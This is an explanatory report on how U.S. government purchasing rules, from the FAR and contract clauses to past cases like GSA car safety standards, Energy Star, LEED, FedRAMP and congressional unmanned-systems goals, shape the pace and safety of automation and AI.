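# How Government Purchasing Rules Affect the Pace and Safety of Automation

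## How government buying rules work

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside firms. The U.S. federal government buys everything from consulting to aircraft carriers this way, under rules on how an agency describes what it wants, chooses a seller and pays. Congress and the White House have long used these rules to pursue aims other than a good price, such as giving work to small businesses and favoring American goods. They have also used them to speed up or slow down automation. A rule can require an agency to buy uncrewed vehicles, but it can also require the agency to test a machine or keep a person in charge of it. The same rules now cover AI models, which agencies buy much as they buy other software.

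Federal agencies committed about $793 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025, $17.8 billion more than the year before after adjusting for inflation. These figures come from *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress. The largest product category was fixed-wing aircraft for defense agencies and drugs and biologicals for civilian ones. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026) gives a slightly higher total of $808 billion. The Pentagon accounted for $521 billion of that, or 64.5%, so its buying practices affect more spending than those of all the civilian agencies combined.

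Neither total shows how much of an AI developer's revenue comes from the government. The share is probably small for firms that sell mainly to businesses and consumers, so federal money alone would give the government little influence over them. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) gives reasons to expect more. The leading developers are already federal suppliers and want more of the business. Earlier in 2026 they saw a contract dispute lead to a government-wide order to stop using the technology of one of them, Anthropic, before a court temporarily blocked the order. Unlike an ordinary customer, the government is also a rule writer and gatekeeper.

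### Who writes the rules

The basic statutes are the Armed Services Procurement Act of 1947, for defense, and the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, for civilian agencies. Congress adds to them through appropriations and defense authorization acts, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2025) explains. Under these statutes, the FAR is a common rulebook for most executive agencies. It took effect in April 1984 and replaced the two main procurement regulations, after a commission that Congress set up in 1969 had found a "burdensome mass and maze" of separate regulations.

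The FAR Council, which maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), has four members: the Secretary of Defense, the heads of NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA, which arranges purchases for other agencies), and the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy, who chairs it. The Administrator works inside the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, so the President's staff helps shape the rules. The council must normally publish a proposed change and take comments for at least 30 days, and the full process can take months or years. Agencies also write their own supplements, of which the Pentagon's is the best known.

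| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How an agency gets out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Agencies, and sellers where the text covers them | Only by an exception in law |
| FAR | The Pentagon, GSA and NASA, through the FAR Council | Agencies | A deviation |
| Agency supplement | The agency head | That agency | A deviation |
| Class deviation | The agency head | That agency | The agency rescinds it |
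| White House memo | OMB | Executive agencies | A waiver, if the memo provides one |
| Department directive | The department's leadership | The department's own staff | A waiver, if the directive provides one |
| Contract clause | The contracting officer, with the seller's agreement | The agency and the seller | Both sides amend it, or the agency does not enforce it |

The last row is the one that matters to a seller, because the FAR governs agencies and only the contract binds the contractor. A safety rule in a regulation or memo therefore does not directly bind a software firm until a contracting officer, the official authorized to sign for the government, writes it into a contract. Courts and other tribunals sometimes make an exception by treating a contract as if it included a clause that the FAR required but the officer left out. New rules generally apply only to new contracts.

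A deviation is a departure from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Omitting a prescribed clause or rewording it without authority counts as one, under the regulation's *Deviations from the FAR*. An individual deviation covers a single contract action, and a class deviation covers many. Since 2025, class deviations have been the main route for changing the rules. After President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR, OMB issued a memo in May 2025, the FAR Council posted model deviations on a website without formally publishing them in the Federal Register, and agencies had 30 days to adopt them, as the National Law Review recounts. Virtually all did, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). By late September 2026, the council had begun eight of the twelve formal rulemakings that are to make the rewrite permanent, and Wiley,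 in its running account *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), expected the other four to begin before the end of the year. Agencies therefore spent a year or more buying under rules that had not yet gone through the ordinary comment process. A White House could use the same fast route to add a safety clause to every AI contract or to remove one.

The new text also makes many rules temporary. Under the version of the FAR's opening part in the Energy Department's *Federal Acquisition Regulations System* (2025), every section not required by statute lapses after four years unless the council renews it. The proposed permanent version calls for a review with public input at least every four years, according to OMB (2026). Under either version, someone has to defend a safety condition periodically if it rests on regulation alone, while a condition in a statute stays until Congress changes it.

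Some purchases fall outside the FAR. Congress has authorized certain agencies to sign "other transactions", which are agreements for research and prototypes that do not count as procurement contracts. The FAR's standard clauses do not apply to them automatically, so the negotiators have many more terms to settle themselves and can include unusual safety terms or none at all.

### A benefits chatbot, from need to termination

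A federal agency that pays disability benefits might want a chatbot to answer applicants' questions. Polsky and Doty (2024) note in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* that chatbots for public inquiries are a common AI purchase. Some of the agency's staff might favor a safety condition requiring the chatbot to answer 95% of a set of test questions correctly and to pass anyone who asks about a refused claim to a human caseworker.

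Program staff first decide what the agency needs. They make the largest safety choice at this stage, before any seller is involved, because they can ask for a tool that explains a program's rules or one that tells people whether they qualify. Written records of this stage may become less detailed, because OMB proposes to replace a five-page regulation on written acquisition plans with a one-page tip sheet and to allow oral plans where appropriate. An agency that plans orally may have no written record of whether anyone considered the effect on caseworkers.

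**Specification.** Staff then turn the need into requirements and decide whether to include the condition. A *purchasing mandate*, a rule that dictates what an agency must buy or what every product it buys must do, would take this decision away from them. For example, if a statute required every public chatbot to offer a route to a human, staff would copy that requirement in. Without a mandate, staff have to justify the condition on its merits, and the FAR's principles weigh somewhat against it because they favor commercial products over solutions unique to the government. A seller whose standard chatbot has no handover feature can cite that principle and ask the agency to drop the condition.

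**Solicitation.** The agency posts a solicitation, a public invitation that sets out its requirements, and companies prepare offers in response. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2015) describes this basic sequence. Open competition is a *purchasing default*, meaning it applies unless an official justifies or approves an alternative. Agencies often depart from this default. Nearly $278 billion of fiscal 2025 spending, about 35%, went to contracts without competition, and the share has stayed between 31% and 38% for a decade, according to the news service Legis1, reporting a Congressional Research Service study of June 2026. An agency with only one possible seller has little leverage if that seller refuses the 95% test.

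The agency may also skip its own solicitation and order through a contract that GSA has already negotiated. According to GAO's *Government Contracting* (2025), agencies spent more than $495 billion on common products and services, including information technology, in fiscal 2024, and OMB has led an effort since 2014 to get them to buy these as a single enterprise. A safety term in a shared contract covers many agencies at once. If GSA leaves it out, each agency has to notice the omission and negotiate the term itself.

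**Scoring.** An agency can use a condition in evaluating offers as a *floor*, which a seller must meet to be eligible, or as a *discriminator*, which is optional but improves a seller's score. In the chatbot purchase, the 95% test could be the floor, and sellers whose model has been through an outside safety evaluation could get extra credit. Tillipman argues that a discriminator is often more powerful at first, because it changes what firms do before anyone announces a requirement, and that it can become a floor later. The discriminator's effect depends on how many points the agency gives it, because a seller can ignore it and still win if price dominates the scoring.

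Scoring also requires information that sellers may withhold. Polsky and Doty describe a government agency that had to compare vendors of AI translation software. One vendor would not share its accuracy figure, which it called proprietary.

Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer must find the winning firm "responsible", which roughly means able and fit to do the work. The officer can look at surveys and databases of past conduct, and agencies can exclude a firm from federal contracting for a period. A chatbot seller that had misreported test results to another agency could be found not responsible, but the officer has wide latitude and could accept the firm's explanation.

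**Contract clauses.** The caseworker handover must appear in the signed contract to bind the seller. If the FAR prescribed a clause requiring it, omitting that clause would take a deviation. A deviation is a form of *waiver*, an official's written permission to skip a requirement. For a single contract, the agency head must authorize the deviation and the contracting officer must document it in the file. If the handover was only the program staff's idea, the officer can trade it away in negotiation without a waiver, and a tribunal would have no prescribed clause to treat as part of the contract.

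The chatbot company probably does not make its own language model but rents one from a developer that has no contract with the agency. The usual way to impose requirements on such a developer is a *flow-down*, a contract term that the main contractor must also impose on its subcontractors. Not every requirement flows down, and the government cannot directly enforce against subcontractors the ones that do. Tillipman points out that main contractors have their own reason to pass obligations along, for example through the terms on which they buy access to a model, because they are responsible for failures further down the chain. But a large developer may refuse to change its standard terms for one small chatbot company.

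**Testing and acceptance.** The agency runs its test questions and accepts or rejects the product. Staff under pressure to launch may informally waive the required score, for example by accepting 91% and planning to fix the rest later. The results also apply only to the chatbot as it was when tested. Developers update and retire models, so a contract that does not require a new test after each change provides less assurance than it appears to.

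**Payment.** Invoices to the government are subject to the False Claims Act, which imposes triple damages and penalties on anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and typically receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Settlements and judgments came to a record of more than $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, of which health care made up over $5.7 billion (Justice Department, *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*). The department has also pursued contractors that knowingly broke cybersecurity requirements, and those cases are probably the closest model for enforcing an AI clause.

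The Energy Department treats compliance with the White House's "Unbiased AI Principles" as "material" to award and payment, according to Tillipman, and its AI clause also applies to subcontractors at every tier. The "material" label could support a case under the False Claims Act, which covers only falsehoods that bear on the government's decision to pay, although courts do not simply accept it. The wording of a company's promise matters at least as much. If a chatbot company certifies that it reran the agency's questions after every update, an investigator can check whether it did. A certification that the chatbot is truthful is harder to challenge, because someone must show both that the chatbot was not truthful and that the company knew.

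Only a contracting officer can end the contract. The standard clause for fixed-price contracts allows this whenever it is "in the Government's interest", so the agency need not prove a breach. Termination would leave the agency without a chatbot, so the threat becomes less credible the more applicants depend on it. Quietly not enforcing a clause is easier. The Commerce Department (2025), for example, told its officers to leave a whistleblower clause tied to the 2009 economic stimulus out of new contracts, and gave them discretion over enforcing it in contracts already signed. That clause appears to be outdated, but an agency could use the same kind of document to do this to a current one. An agency that wants to add a new safety rule to an existing contract must offer the seller something in return.

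### How a buying rule can change a product

A large guaranteed order lets a firm invest in a product that private customers do not yet want. This works best where the government is the main buyer, as it is for weapons. It probably has much less effect on a general-purpose chatbot with millions of private users.

With a shared standard, sellers don't have to negotiate separately with each buyer. In March 2024 the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 150 local, county and state agencies led by San José, released a common fact sheet for AI vendors to fill in and standard clauses to go with it. A city too small to bargain with a software firm can attach the coalition's terms instead of drafting its own.

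Because keeping two product lines costs more, a government standard can spread to products sold to other buyers. Tillipman says accessible software spread this way, because vendors that had to serve federal users with disabilities found it cheaper to build accessibility into every copy. A language model developer, however, can give one customer different instructions, filters or hosting without training a second model, so Polsky and Doty's claim that firms "cannot sell different products to different jurisdictions" seems too strong for language models. A condition that a seller can meet by changing a setting may apply only to the government's copy. Conditions that affect training are more likely to change what everyone gets, because training twice is expensive.

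Buying rules can also force testing that would not otherwise happen, or whose results would otherwise stay private. But in Tillipman's view, agencies generally lack the expertise and test environments to judge an advanced model themselves, so they rely on central bodies. In March 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform through which agencies try out and adopt AI. The GovAI Coalition puts more of the burden on the seller, who must provide a fact sheet covering training and test data, performance and bias, and keep it accurate under the contract.

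## Safer cars, accessible software and secure cloud services, 1964–2025

Congress and the White House attached safety and quality conditions to federal purchases long before agencies bought AI. In several cases, private buyers also got the features the government required. It is often hard to tell how much federal purchasing contributed to this, because regulators and private customers were pushing for similar changes.

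### Cars and airbags

According to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, a Federal Highway Administration history, highway deaths in the United States reached 47,700 in 1964, when carmakers still largely set their own safety rules. In August of that year Congress passed *Public Law 88-515* (1964), which barred federal agencies from buying passenger vehicles that lacked the safety devices GSA required. GSA had a year to publish its first standards. The ban took effect a year and 90 days after publication, which gave carmakers time to change their designs. The law exempted vehicles for combat and field training.

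GSA already had the power to set such standards, but until then it had asked only for standard or optional equipment that carmakers offered. On June 30, 1965, it published standards for 1967 models. Weingroff lists the 17 features they covered, including seat belt anchorages, a padded dashboard, an impact-absorbing steering wheel, dual brakes and a standard gear order for automatic transmissions.

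A year later Congress regulated every new car. The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required the Secretary of Commerce to issue the first national standards by January 31, 1967, less than five months away, and to base them on existing standards. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) traced the origin of each of the first 22 standards for passenger cars and found that 16 came wholly or partly from GSA's. For example, the steering column standard, a rewrite of GSA's, limits the force on the chest to 2,500 pounds when a body strikes the column at 15 miles per hour.

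It is less clear that federal orders put this equipment into private cars. Carmakers had worked on energy-absorbing steering columns for more than eight years before the national rule, and all General Motors cars and some Chryslers already had them. Production cars also had door latches of the required kind by then. GSA may have sped up some of this, since its standards applied to 1967 models, but research that began in the 1950s cannot have been a response to a 1964 law.

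The purchasing rule's clearer contribution was to give regulators a text they could adopt quickly and the industry would accept. Carmakers saw no need for one of the 22 standards, a rule on wheel nuts and discs, and sued over the first version of another, but they supported the rest. They thought less of the next ten standards, most of which regulators had developed themselves, and considered four of them to be of questionable value. Bunch and Kubacki took these ratings from a consultant who had handled safety standards for the manufacturers' association, so the ratings indicate what the industry would accept and don't measure how many lives each rule saved.

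Other buying rules also did not allow for the cost of the new equipment. In 1968 GSA told a Senate subcommittee that its main problem in buying cars was a legal limit of $1,500 on the wholesale price of a new sedan. Walberg (1968), writing in the trade magazine *Automotive Fleet*, relayed a report that rising prices and a lack of bids might lead GSA to buy compact cars, possibly including foreign ones.

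GSA bought ahead of regulation again in the mid-1980s. It and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that grew out of the 1966 act, ordered 5,000 1985-model Ford Tempos with factory-fitted driver airbags. Only Ford bid. The Pentagon bought another 300, and GSA later added 1,500 of the 1987 model. NHTSA also paid to fit airbags to 539 state police cars. Some in Congress asked whether NHTSA was allowed to run these projects, and GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) concluded that it could run them as research and encourage fleet owners to order cars with airbags.

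*Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) records 167 crashes in which the airbags inflated. Fourteen drivers in these crashes had moderate or serious injuries, and none had anything worse. Two bags also inflated in parked, empty cars, which led to design changes in both systems. In another crash, the driver of a Tempo died when it met a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 miles per hour, which destroyed the car's electrical system before the bag could inflate. Roberts gives no injury rates for similar cars without airbags, so the figures are better evidence that the bags worked reliably, over some 315 million miles of driving, than that they saved lives.

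It is unclear whether GSA's order spread airbags to private cars. On July 11, 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole signed a rule requiring driver airbags or automatic seat belts in all cars by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). Every carmaker had to prepare for that rule whether or not it sold to GSA. The federal fleet was probably more useful as a large trial, which found two faults before most drivers had an airbag.

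### Energy-saving computers and accessible software

In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers and monitors that switch to a low-power "sleep" state when idle. To qualify, a device could use no more than 30 watts while asleep, about 70% less than in normal use. Battery-powered laptops already had such features, but manufacturers saw no demand for them in desktop machines. According to Energy Star's *Product Retrospective* (2012), a product specialist at one large manufacturer said the marketing department had told the team not to bother.

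The White House's *Executive Order 12845* (1993) then created demand for Energy Star equipment by giving agencies 180 days from April 21, 1993, to start buying only personal computers, monitors and printers that met the program's requirements. An agency head could exempt a purchase on grounds such as price or availability, but had to report the exemptions to GSA every year. Sellers also had to ship the machines with the sleep feature switched on, so it did not depend on users' habits. EPA staff had found that telling people to turn off their computers did not work, according to GCN's *Green's salad days* (2007). GCN put the possible saving from switching off idle machines at about $80 a year for each computer, or roughly $125 million across the government's 1.5 million computers.

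Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues recall in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power* that manufacturers paid little attention to the label before the order and signed up "almost overnight" after it. By the end of 1994, more than 2,000 models qualified and all the major manufacturers were taking part. People who ran or worked with these programs wrote both accounts, and neither compares computers with similar equipment that the order left out. The sequence is still fairly persuasive evidence that the order made a difference, because the technology and the label already existed and manufacturers had largely ignored them.

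President George W. Bush used the same method in 2001, when he ordered agencies to buy products that draw one watt or less on standby, where this was cost-effective. There was not yet an agreed definition of standby or a way to measure it. Energy Department officials first proposed to count any time when a product was off or not doing its main job. After several rounds of talks with industry, they settled on the lowest power that a product draws while plugged in. This requires only one simple measurement for any kind of product, but a machine with a full off-switch measures zero watts even if nobody uses the switch.

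Cutting standby power typically added a dollar or less to the cost of making a device. Officials still had to write a test method, pick the products to cover and set up a public database so that federal buyers could find compliant models. The database grew from 80 products at the start of 2002 to nearly 1,500 a year later. Harris and colleagues stress that an order is only a starting point, because thousands of federal buyers have to hear about it and find it in the rules they use every day.

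Congress strengthened Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act in 1998, and since 2001 it has required federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use, with limited exceptions. Accessible software spread to other buyers, and according to Tillipman the paperwork did too. Vendors had to document how far their products met the federal standard, and other public bodies and private companies began to ask for the same documents. These documents are useful to buyers without accessibility experts. However, a document that the vendor fills in is weaker evidence than a meter reading, and a buyer who never tries the software with a screen reader may not discover that the document is wrong.

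### Did private builders follow? A test in California

In these cases, no one compared places or products with the rule to similar ones without it. Simcoe and Toffel made that comparison for buildings in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014). Some California cities required their own new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a nonprofit group's rating system that awards points for design features and performance. The rules did not apply to private developers, so if developers in those cities registered more buildings for LEED than developers in similar cities without the rules, the government's buying had probably influenced them.

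The data covered 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopt such rules tend to be larger, richer and greener, so a plain comparison would mislead. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched 26 adopting cities with 180 others that had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, a rough measure of how green the residents were. They left out the four largest cities, which had no good match. Adopting cities had 2.1 more private LEED registrations for each year since adoption, about 30% of the average total of 7.4. Cities that bordered an adopter but had no rule themselves had about 12% more registrations than their own matched group. The number of architects, contractors and other professionals who passed the LEED exam also rose faster in adopting cities.

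Simcoe and Toffel also examined how the rules worked. The effect was no stronger in greener cities, as it should have been if the rules had mainly raised awareness, or in small markets, as it should have been if they had mainly lowered prices by giving suppliers more work. Simcoe and Toffel favor a third explanation, that the rules broke a deadlock. Developers did not want to build green until local architects and contractors knew how, and those professionals did not want to train until developers asked for it. By ordering green buildings, a city became the professionals' first customer. To support this explanation, Simcoe and Toffel looked at green building rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away, which should affect a local developer only by adding to the region's trained professionals. Where there were more of these professionals, private developers registered more buildings, and each private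 registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city.

The size of the effect is uncertain. When the analysis followed each city before and after adoption, the extra growth was statistically significant in the larger group of neighboring cities but not in the adopting cities. Professionals in neighboring cities were also earning accreditation faster than those in their matched group before the rules took effect. In an earlier version of the study, which NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* summarizes, LEED spread nearly twice as fast in adopting cities, so the estimate shrank a good deal with revision.

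Government buying could also reduce private buying, for example by using up a limited supply or by convincing private buyers that the state is already doing enough. Simcoe and Toffel found no clear example of this in government green purchasing, and they cite work by the economist Kenneth Corts showing that government purchases of cars able to run on ethanol led more local filling stations to sell it. But researchers have less reason to study rules that changed nothing, so the known cases probably make spread to private markets look more common than it is.

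### Cloud security and contractor cybersecurity

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets a common security baseline for cloud services, which are computing and software that a vendor runs on its own machines. The Office of Management and Budget created it by memo in December 2011 so that agencies could rely on one security review instead of each repeating the work. The program began as guidance, but as Tillipman describes, it soon became in practice a minimum requirement for selling cloud services to the government. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

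The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's program for its contractors, took longer. It grew out of a 2010 executive order that set up a common system for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. Contractors holding such information later had to follow a list of security controls, but mostly assessed their own compliance. The first version of CMMC, in January 2020, had five levels and relied on outside assessors at all of them. Contractors objected to the cost and complexity. In November 2021 the Pentagon cut the levels to three and let all firms at the lowest level, and some at the middle one, assess themselves. The contract clause that now enforces the program took effect in November 2025, 15 years after the executive order, with a phase-in over three years. Tillipman expects government testing of frontier AI models to change from a preference to a requirement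 in a similar way.

The most common complaint about FedRAMP and CMMC is that they favor large firms, because certification has a high fixed cost that a small supplier must recover from fewer sales. The Pentagon's own estimates support this, putting the cost of an outside assessment at the middle level of CMMC at about $105,000 for a small firm and $118,000 for a larger one. The Pentagon replied that these firms should have been following the underlying controls since the end of 2017, so the program adds only the cost of proving it. That is a fair answer to the claim that CMMC imposes new security work, but a small firm that was already complying still has to pay for the proof. One FedRAMP authorization can serve many agencies, which saves agencies and suppliers from repeating the review, but a startup with only one interested agency gets little of that benefit.

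### When private buyers followed

The clearest successes had a standard that someone could check quickly. A meter can show whether a device draws more than thirty watts, and a laboratory can measure the force of a steering column. Cloud security has no test that simple, so somebody has to pay for assessors, and sellers have more room to dispute what the standard should include. Even a simple measure can miss its purpose. LEED, for example, rates design more than energy use, and the evidence that LEED buildings cost less to run is mixed.

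Selling one product line to all customers also helped. The officials behind the standby order chose which products to cover partly on this basis and left out custom-made and military equipment. Lead time kept the cost down as well, since a carmaker or computer maker could make the change in its next redesign.

Private buyers also stood to gain, because energy-saving computers cut their electricity bills and studies had found that LEED buildings rent for 3% to 5% more. Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting the same result where the government is a small customer, the buyer gains little directly, or standards and technology are already mature. LEED was just emerging as the leading standard during the period they studied, and government accounts for a large share of construction spending.

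A fixed standard can also limit improvement, because sellers have little reason to exceed the level that qualifies them. EPA avoided this by tightening its sleep-mode power limit in stages, from 30 watts to 2 or less. GSA seems to have let its car standards fall behind once national ones existed, although the 1966 act expressly allowed government buyers to demand more than the national minimum. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that GSA "again" set advanced standards for federal vehicles, and that the Transportation Department learn from those vehicles when raising the standards for everyone else.

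## Congress orders unmanned aircraft and vehicles, 2000–2012

The buying rules for cars and computers worked partly because manufacturers could already make what the rules required. In 2000 Congress set targets for weapons that nobody yet made. It gave the armed forces ten years to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned, and fifteen years to do the same for ground combat vehicles. In 2006 it told the Pentagon to prefer unmanned systems in all new programs. By 2012 the military owned thousands of unmanned aircraft and ground robots, but almost none were of the types the targets covered, and people controlled most of them remotely. Over the same period, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, offered prizes for self-driving vehicles, but private companies became the main buyers of that technology.

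### The one-third goals

The U.S. Congress set the two fractions and their dates in Section 220 of the defense act for fiscal 2001. The section made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" to field "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", but it did not require any service to buy anything, and Congress set no penalty for missing either date. The Secretary of Defense had to submit one report, by January 31, 2001. Congress also set aside $100 million that DARPA could spend only on joint demonstrations with the services.

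The definitions made the targets much narrower than they sound. The deep-strike fleet meant the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for 2010, plus at least 30 unmanned aircraft able to penetrate "fully operational enemy air defense systems". The Predator, a slow propeller-driven drone, could not do that, so buying more Predators would not have brought the Air Force closer to the goal. Ground combat vehicles meant only those the Army bought through Future Combat Systems, its plan for a new family of networked vehicles. An article on the website of CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes the goal as covering 30 percent of all Army vehicles, which is far broader than the law. Because the target covered only one program, it would no longer apply to any vehicles if the Army dropped that program.

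Congress defined "unmanned" loosely. A vehicle could be autonomous, semi-autonomous or remotely controlled, as long as the military could send it out, give it a new task, recover it and use it again. A contractor could therefore meet the goal with a vehicle that a soldier steered by radio, and would get no extra credit for one that needed less supervision.

The goals came from Senator John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee. According to *Senators Love Robots* (2006), a post on Military.com, nobody expected the services to meet them literally. The report that Congress demanded probably mattered more, because each service had to work out an unmanned alternative for it. The Army had to plan how Future Combat Systems could meet the one-third goal. The Navy had to plan an unmanned combat aircraft that could fly from carriers and have as much as possible in common with the Air Force's.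 The Air Force had to compare its planned fleet with one that would meet the 2010 goal. All three had to estimate costs through 2030. Pentagon leaders again set a numerical target with a deadline in the Replicator drone initiative of 2023.

### A preference, and a reply that nothing need change

Congress tried a different method in the *John Warner National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2007* (2006). Section 941 required the Secretary of Defense to write a department-wide policy that included "a preference for unmanned systems in acquisition programs for new systems". Any program to develop a crewed system would need a certification that an unmanned one was "incapable of meeting program requirements". On paper, this was a strong purchasing default. Normally a program can choose a crewed aircraft because it is somewhat cheaper or more capable, but under Section 941 it could do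 so only if an unmanned one could not meet the requirements.

The section had two weak points. Congress did not say who would sign the certification, what evidence it needed or who would check it. The services also write the program requirements, so a service that wanted a crewed aircraft could require something only a crew could do.

The Secretary had 120 days, until February 2007, to send Congress the policy, a schedule for replacing crewed systems and an assessment of progress toward the one-third goals. The Pentagon sent an interim report and summarized its position in its *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*. Officials concluded that existing policies matched what Congress intended "without additional policy development", because the buying rules already favored advanced technology, which includes unmanned systems. This argument addresses the law's preference for unmanned systems but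 not its certification requirement, because a general preference for advanced technology doesn't require officials to show that the unmanned option would fail.

In April 2009, the Department of Defense gave a fuller answer in its *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*, which it presented as the implementation plan that Congress had ordered. The department added that the roadmap's projections did not mean that anyone had decided to pursue the systems or had budgeted for them. The roadmap also cited the wrong section of the 2006 act as the source of the preference.

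Congress was not consistent. In its defense act for fiscal 2006, it restricted new unmanned aircraft programs, and in the 2007 act it clarified that the restriction did not apply to systems already under contract or funded. It also used the 2007 act to order an independent cost estimate of Future Combat Systems, the only program on which the goal for unmanned ground vehicles depended.

Section 220 no longer has practical force because both its dates have passed. Section 941 has no end date, so its preference remains in effect unless Congress has repealed it. But it only requires the Secretary to have a policy, and it gives outsiders no way to enforce one. The Pentagon has maintained since 2007 that it already had such a policy.

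### What the services bought

In April 2003 the Congressional Research Service (2003) listed five major types of unmanned aircraft that the military had: the Predator, Global Hawk, Pioneer, Hunter and Shadow. Their accident rate was 100 times that of crewed aircraft. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq greatly expanded the fleet. By October 2006, unmanned aircraft had flown almost 400,000 hours in the two wars, not counting hand-launched models. By 2012 the Pentagon had about 7,500 unmanned aircraft and fewer than 11,000 crewed ones. More than 5,000 of the unmanned ones were Ravens, small reconnaissance planes that soldiers launch by hand. The Predator and the larger Reaper carried missiles, but neither could survive against modern air defenses. The military had no unmanned deep-strike aircraft, as Section 220 defined them, in service in 2010.

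On the ground, the Pentagon bought more than 6,000 robots for Iraq and Afghanistan by early 2009. Robots had responded to more than 11,000 roadside bombs and suspected bombs by October 2006. *The Pentagon's Robots*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, put the price of some at only several thousand dollars each and described soldiers controlling them remotely to disarm bombs and scout dangerous areas. The robots kept bomb disposal teams out of danger, one of the reasons for wanting unmanned systems. None of them was a combat vehicle bought through Future Combat Systems, so they did not count either.

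The Pentagon's spending plans fell far short of both goals. For fiscal 2007 to 2013 it planned to spend $24.3 billion on its regular unmanned programs, of which about $21.6 billion was for aircraft, $2.1 billion for ground vehicles and $0.6 billion for vessels. Its plan for fiscal 2009 to 2013 included $8.9 billion to buy unmanned aircraft and $210 million to buy unmanned ground vehicles. Planned research on ground vehicles fell from about $1.3 billion in 2009 to $69 million in 2013. If the Pentagon had expected a third of its new combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, it would have had to plan much larger purchases.

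### The programs that could have met the goals

DARPA's *Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Advanced Technology Demonstration* (1998) invited proposals in March 1998, more than two years before Congress set its goals in law. The aviation news site FlightGlobal described a $125 million project with the Air Force to build two aircraft that could attack air defenses and mobile targets. The aircraft, Boeing's X-45A, was due to fly in early 2001 and demonstrate weapons delivery in 2002, but it first flew in May 2002.

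In 2003 the Pentagon combined this work with the Navy's separate project to form the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems program, much as Congress had asked when it called for the two services' aircraft to have as much in common as possible. The Pentagon split up the joint program in 2006. The Air Force turned to a new long-range bomber, and the Navy kept a smaller project to show that an unmanned jet could operate from a carrier. *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007), another Military.com post, contrasted the program's end with the 2010 target. Pentagon officials nonetheless wrote in the 2007 roadmap that it would enable them to take steps toward that target. The Navy's demonstrator, the X-47B, landed on a carrier in 2013 but never went into production.

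The Army's unmanned vehicles depended on the Future Combat Systems program. The 2009 roadmap still listed the program's main ones, the Armed Robotic Vehicle and the smaller MULE, which was planned in versions for carrying supplies, clearing mines and fighting. The month the roadmap came out, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the program's crewed vehicles, which in his view did not reflect what the Army had learned about roadside bombs. The Pentagon dissolved the whole program later that year, and the Army ended the MULE in 2011. After that, the class of vehicles that Section 220 counted no longer existed, so the 2015 goal was impossible to meet or measure.

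Generals still wanted the vehicles. In August 2011, four years before the deadline, Breaking Defense's *Budget Cuts Forces Reboot of Army UAS Plan* (2011) reported that Lieutenant General Rick Lynch had called for unmanned vehicles to clear routes of bombs, drive in supply convoys and serve as tanks that copied the movements of crewed ones. Another general, Walter Davis, supported more armed robots but said the country would first have to deal with the moral questions they raise. He also proposed a new organization to test unmanned equipment and get it to soldiers faster. The request for convoy trucks and the proposal for a test organization suggest that neither the goals nor the preference had given the Army a working way to get from research to purchase.

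### Paying for results in the desert

Under an ordinary research contract, the government pays a chosen firm for its work, whether or not the work succeeds. A prize is open to many competitors, and the government pays only if one of them meets a stated test. In the defense act for fiscal 2000, Congress authorized DARPA to award prizes, and DARPA used that authority to hold three races. The vehicles had to drive without human help, so the rules did not allow remote control, which was enough for Section 220.

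| Race | Task | Result | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | About 150 miles of desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada | No finishers; the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles | $1 million, not awarded |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert in at most 10 hours | Four vehicles of 23 finished in time, and a fifth finished late; Stanford University won in 6 hours 54 minutes | $2 million |
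| November 2007 | 60 miles on the streets of a closed air base in at most 6 hours, with other traffic | Six of 11 finalists finished; Carnegie Mellon University won in 4 hours 10 minutes | $2 million |

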